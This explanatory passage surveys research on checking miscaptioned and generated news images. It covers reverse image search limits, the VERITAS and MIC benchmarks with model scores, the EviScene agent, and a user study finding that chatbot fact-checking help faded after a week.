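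The test also withheld evidence that a person would look at early on, such as publication dates. To keep the comparison fair, it gave the systems only the titles of the web pages for the real pictures. A system that read whole pages would probably do better.

Unlike a verdict, a list of facts about a picture is also useful when someone reposts the picture with a new caption. Six students judged 90 new captions for 30 pictures. Three students used COVE's lists, which raised their accuracy from 34 to 86 percent, and three used SNIFFER's explanations, which raised theirs from 39 to 60 percent. The researchers chose pictures for which the systems had already caught one false caption, so the evidence was probably better than usual.

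### When a search finds nothing or the wrong thing

An image search that finds no earlier copy is weak evidence that a picture is new. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 old and 100 new flood pictures, and the search finds earlier copies of 66 of the old ones and none of the new ones. Of the 134 pictures without a result, 34, or about 25 percent, would be old. When a search finds nothing, the checker can try other engines, search for words that describe the scene, or look for landmarks and signs.

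A search may also return pages that repeat the false claim. One of COVE's rules accepts a caption as accurate if the exact wording appears with the picture elsewhere on the web. That is reasonable for newspaper captions, but the rule would also accept "Mill Street, Aldermere, yesterday afternoon" if twenty people had copied it from one another. Tonglet and colleagues tried accepting evidence only from a list of reliable websites, which lowered performance slightly. A person checking a caption should treat twenty copies of a post as one source and find out where the first poster got the picture.

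The hardest mismatches to notice are captions that name the right person but the wrong event. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of David Cameron, then the British prime minister, captioned as a campaign visit to Frinton-on-Sea in Essex. The picture does show Cameron, but the search results link it to a speech in Kingston, Jamaica. A program that only checks the name would accept the caption. The background may not help either, because close-ups of politicians at lecterns look much alike.

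A location check can also succeed when the caption is wrong. If the old photograph showed Mill Street during a flood six years ago, street-level imagery would confirm the location, and only the date would be wrong. To catch the error, the checker would need an earlier copy of the photograph or a visible detail that has since changed, such as a shopfront.

### Evidence published after the claim

A fact check published the next day is useful evidence for someone checking a post, but it reveals the answer in a test, because the first person to check the claim could not have read it. Language models create the same problem if their training data includes the fact check.

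*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding 1,000 new claims every quarter. The collection has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, based on the work of 104 fact-checking organisations, and many include pictures or videos. Anyone who uses a web search in the test must exclude pages published after the claim.

Systems rate each claim from −1 (misleading) to +1 (acceptable), with 0 for too little information. The main measure is the mean squared error, the average of (predicted rating − true rating)². Rating a clearly false claim as clearly true gives a squared error of 4, while rating it 0 gives 1. The table shows results for claims from the first quarter of 2026, along with accuracy when the ratings are reduced to three answers.

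| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 44.2% | 50.2% |

Searching helped all four models, and the best did far better than the systems in the COVE tests, although the claims and rules differ too much for a direct comparison. A model would have an error of 0.183 if it completely reversed about one answer in 22 and got the rest exactly right. Newer models have replaced several of the four, so current systems may do better.

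Rothermel and colleagues found that, without search, the models' average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before the end of their training data to over 0.8 on later claims. A good score on older claims may therefore reflect memory as much as skill at checking.

The scores for true claims might be higher or lower on real posts. Only about 0.3 percent of the fact checks concerned claims that were acceptable as they stood, so language models wrote corrected versions of false claims to make up half of the test.

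### Generated pictures and true claims

Tracing a picture's source is less useful for a newly generated picture, but a checker can still ask whether the scene is factually right. *EVISCENE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that takes a picture without a caption and decides whether evidence supports or refutes what it shows. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action based on what it has found so far. This one can zoom in on a sign, search the web, read a page, compare two pictures and then return to the original with a new question.

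The researchers tested it on 1,527 photographs and generated images, about three-quarters of which showed something false. They measured balanced accuracy and how often the explanation contained enough evidence for the verdict.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, looking at the picture only | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 as an EviScene agent | 78.1% | 50.5% |
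| Gemini 3.7 Flash, looking at the picture only | 75.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash as an EviScene agent | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained as an EviScene agent | 79.1% | 52.3% |

The tools improved the verdicts slightly and the evidence greatly. An editor who has to defend a decision would care about the evidence scores in the second column, but even the best system gave enough evidence only about half the time. Wang and colleagues also warn that pages about the same person or place may concern a different event, so the agent has to compare details before using a page as evidence.

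EviScene would not catch the false caption on the old flood photograph if it were given only the picture. The photograph shows a real flood, so "supported" would be the correct answer about the scene. The checker would still have to compare the place and date in EviScene's evidence with the caption.

*MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the opposite case, in which the claim is true but a generated picture has one wrong detail. For example, an accurate report that Mill Street flooded might be illustrated with a generated street whose road signs are from another country. A forensic detector might find that the picture is generated, but it would not identify the signs as wrong.

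The MIC-Bench test has 4,406 captions from real news. Each appears once with its own photograph and once with a version in which an image editor changed one thing. The changes fall into nine types: clothing, flags, gestures, signs, architecture, infrastructure, technology, branding and environment. A program has to determine whether the picture fits the caption, name the type of error, describe the altered detail and explain why it is wrong.

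The researchers' model, MIC, had an average F1 of 94.9 percent over the two verdicts. Its average fell to 90.3 percent when the edits added things that were not in its training data. The best general model they compared reached 64.0 percent. SNIFFER reached 46.7 percent, which is unsurprising because its developers built it for real photographs.

MIC may have outperformed the other models partly by learning to recognise traces left by the image editor, as the retrained detectors did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Only the pictures that didn't match their captions had gone through an editor. But those traces alone would not reveal the type of error, which MIC identified correctly in 90 percent of cases. MIC also beat the other models on pictures from a new generator, though it could have relied on traces that the generators share. A better control would be to run the unchanged photographs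 through the same editor and check whether MIC still classifies them as matching their captions.

### Whether a chatbot helps people check

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether these methods help ordinary readers. They ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their plan in advance, with about 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore. The false items paired authentic photographs with false captions. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four groups:

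- The first group received no help.
- The second saw links to the sources.
- The third read a written explanation.
- The fourth talked to a chatbot that asked about the picture, the caption, the source and the other evidence before giving its verdict.

The chatbot followed SNIFFER's order of checks but ran on Llama 3.1, a general language model, so SNIFFER's accuracy figures don't apply to it.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the group without help at telling true items from false ones, by 0.097 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen chatbot user would score better than a randomly chosen person without help about 53 percent of the time. The links and the written explanation had smaller effects that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the chatbot and written explanation groups was also small, so these results don't show that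 the chatbot was better than the written explanation. All three kinds of help made people less willing to share false items, by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations.

A week later, 2,142 people judged more items without help, and none of the groups kept an advantage. The chatbot group lost 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the group that had received no help. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people came to trust the chatbot's verdict and did not learn to check for themselves. In India, the decline also appeared on items the chatbot had never discussed.

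The evidence that the chatbot left people worse off is weaker than the evidence that its benefit faded. The combined decline had a p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Some results from India and Singapore were stronger, but they came from dividing the data in several ways, and the US showed no consistent effect. The experiment also involved only one short session, so it doesn't show whether regular practice at finding earlier copies would teach people more.
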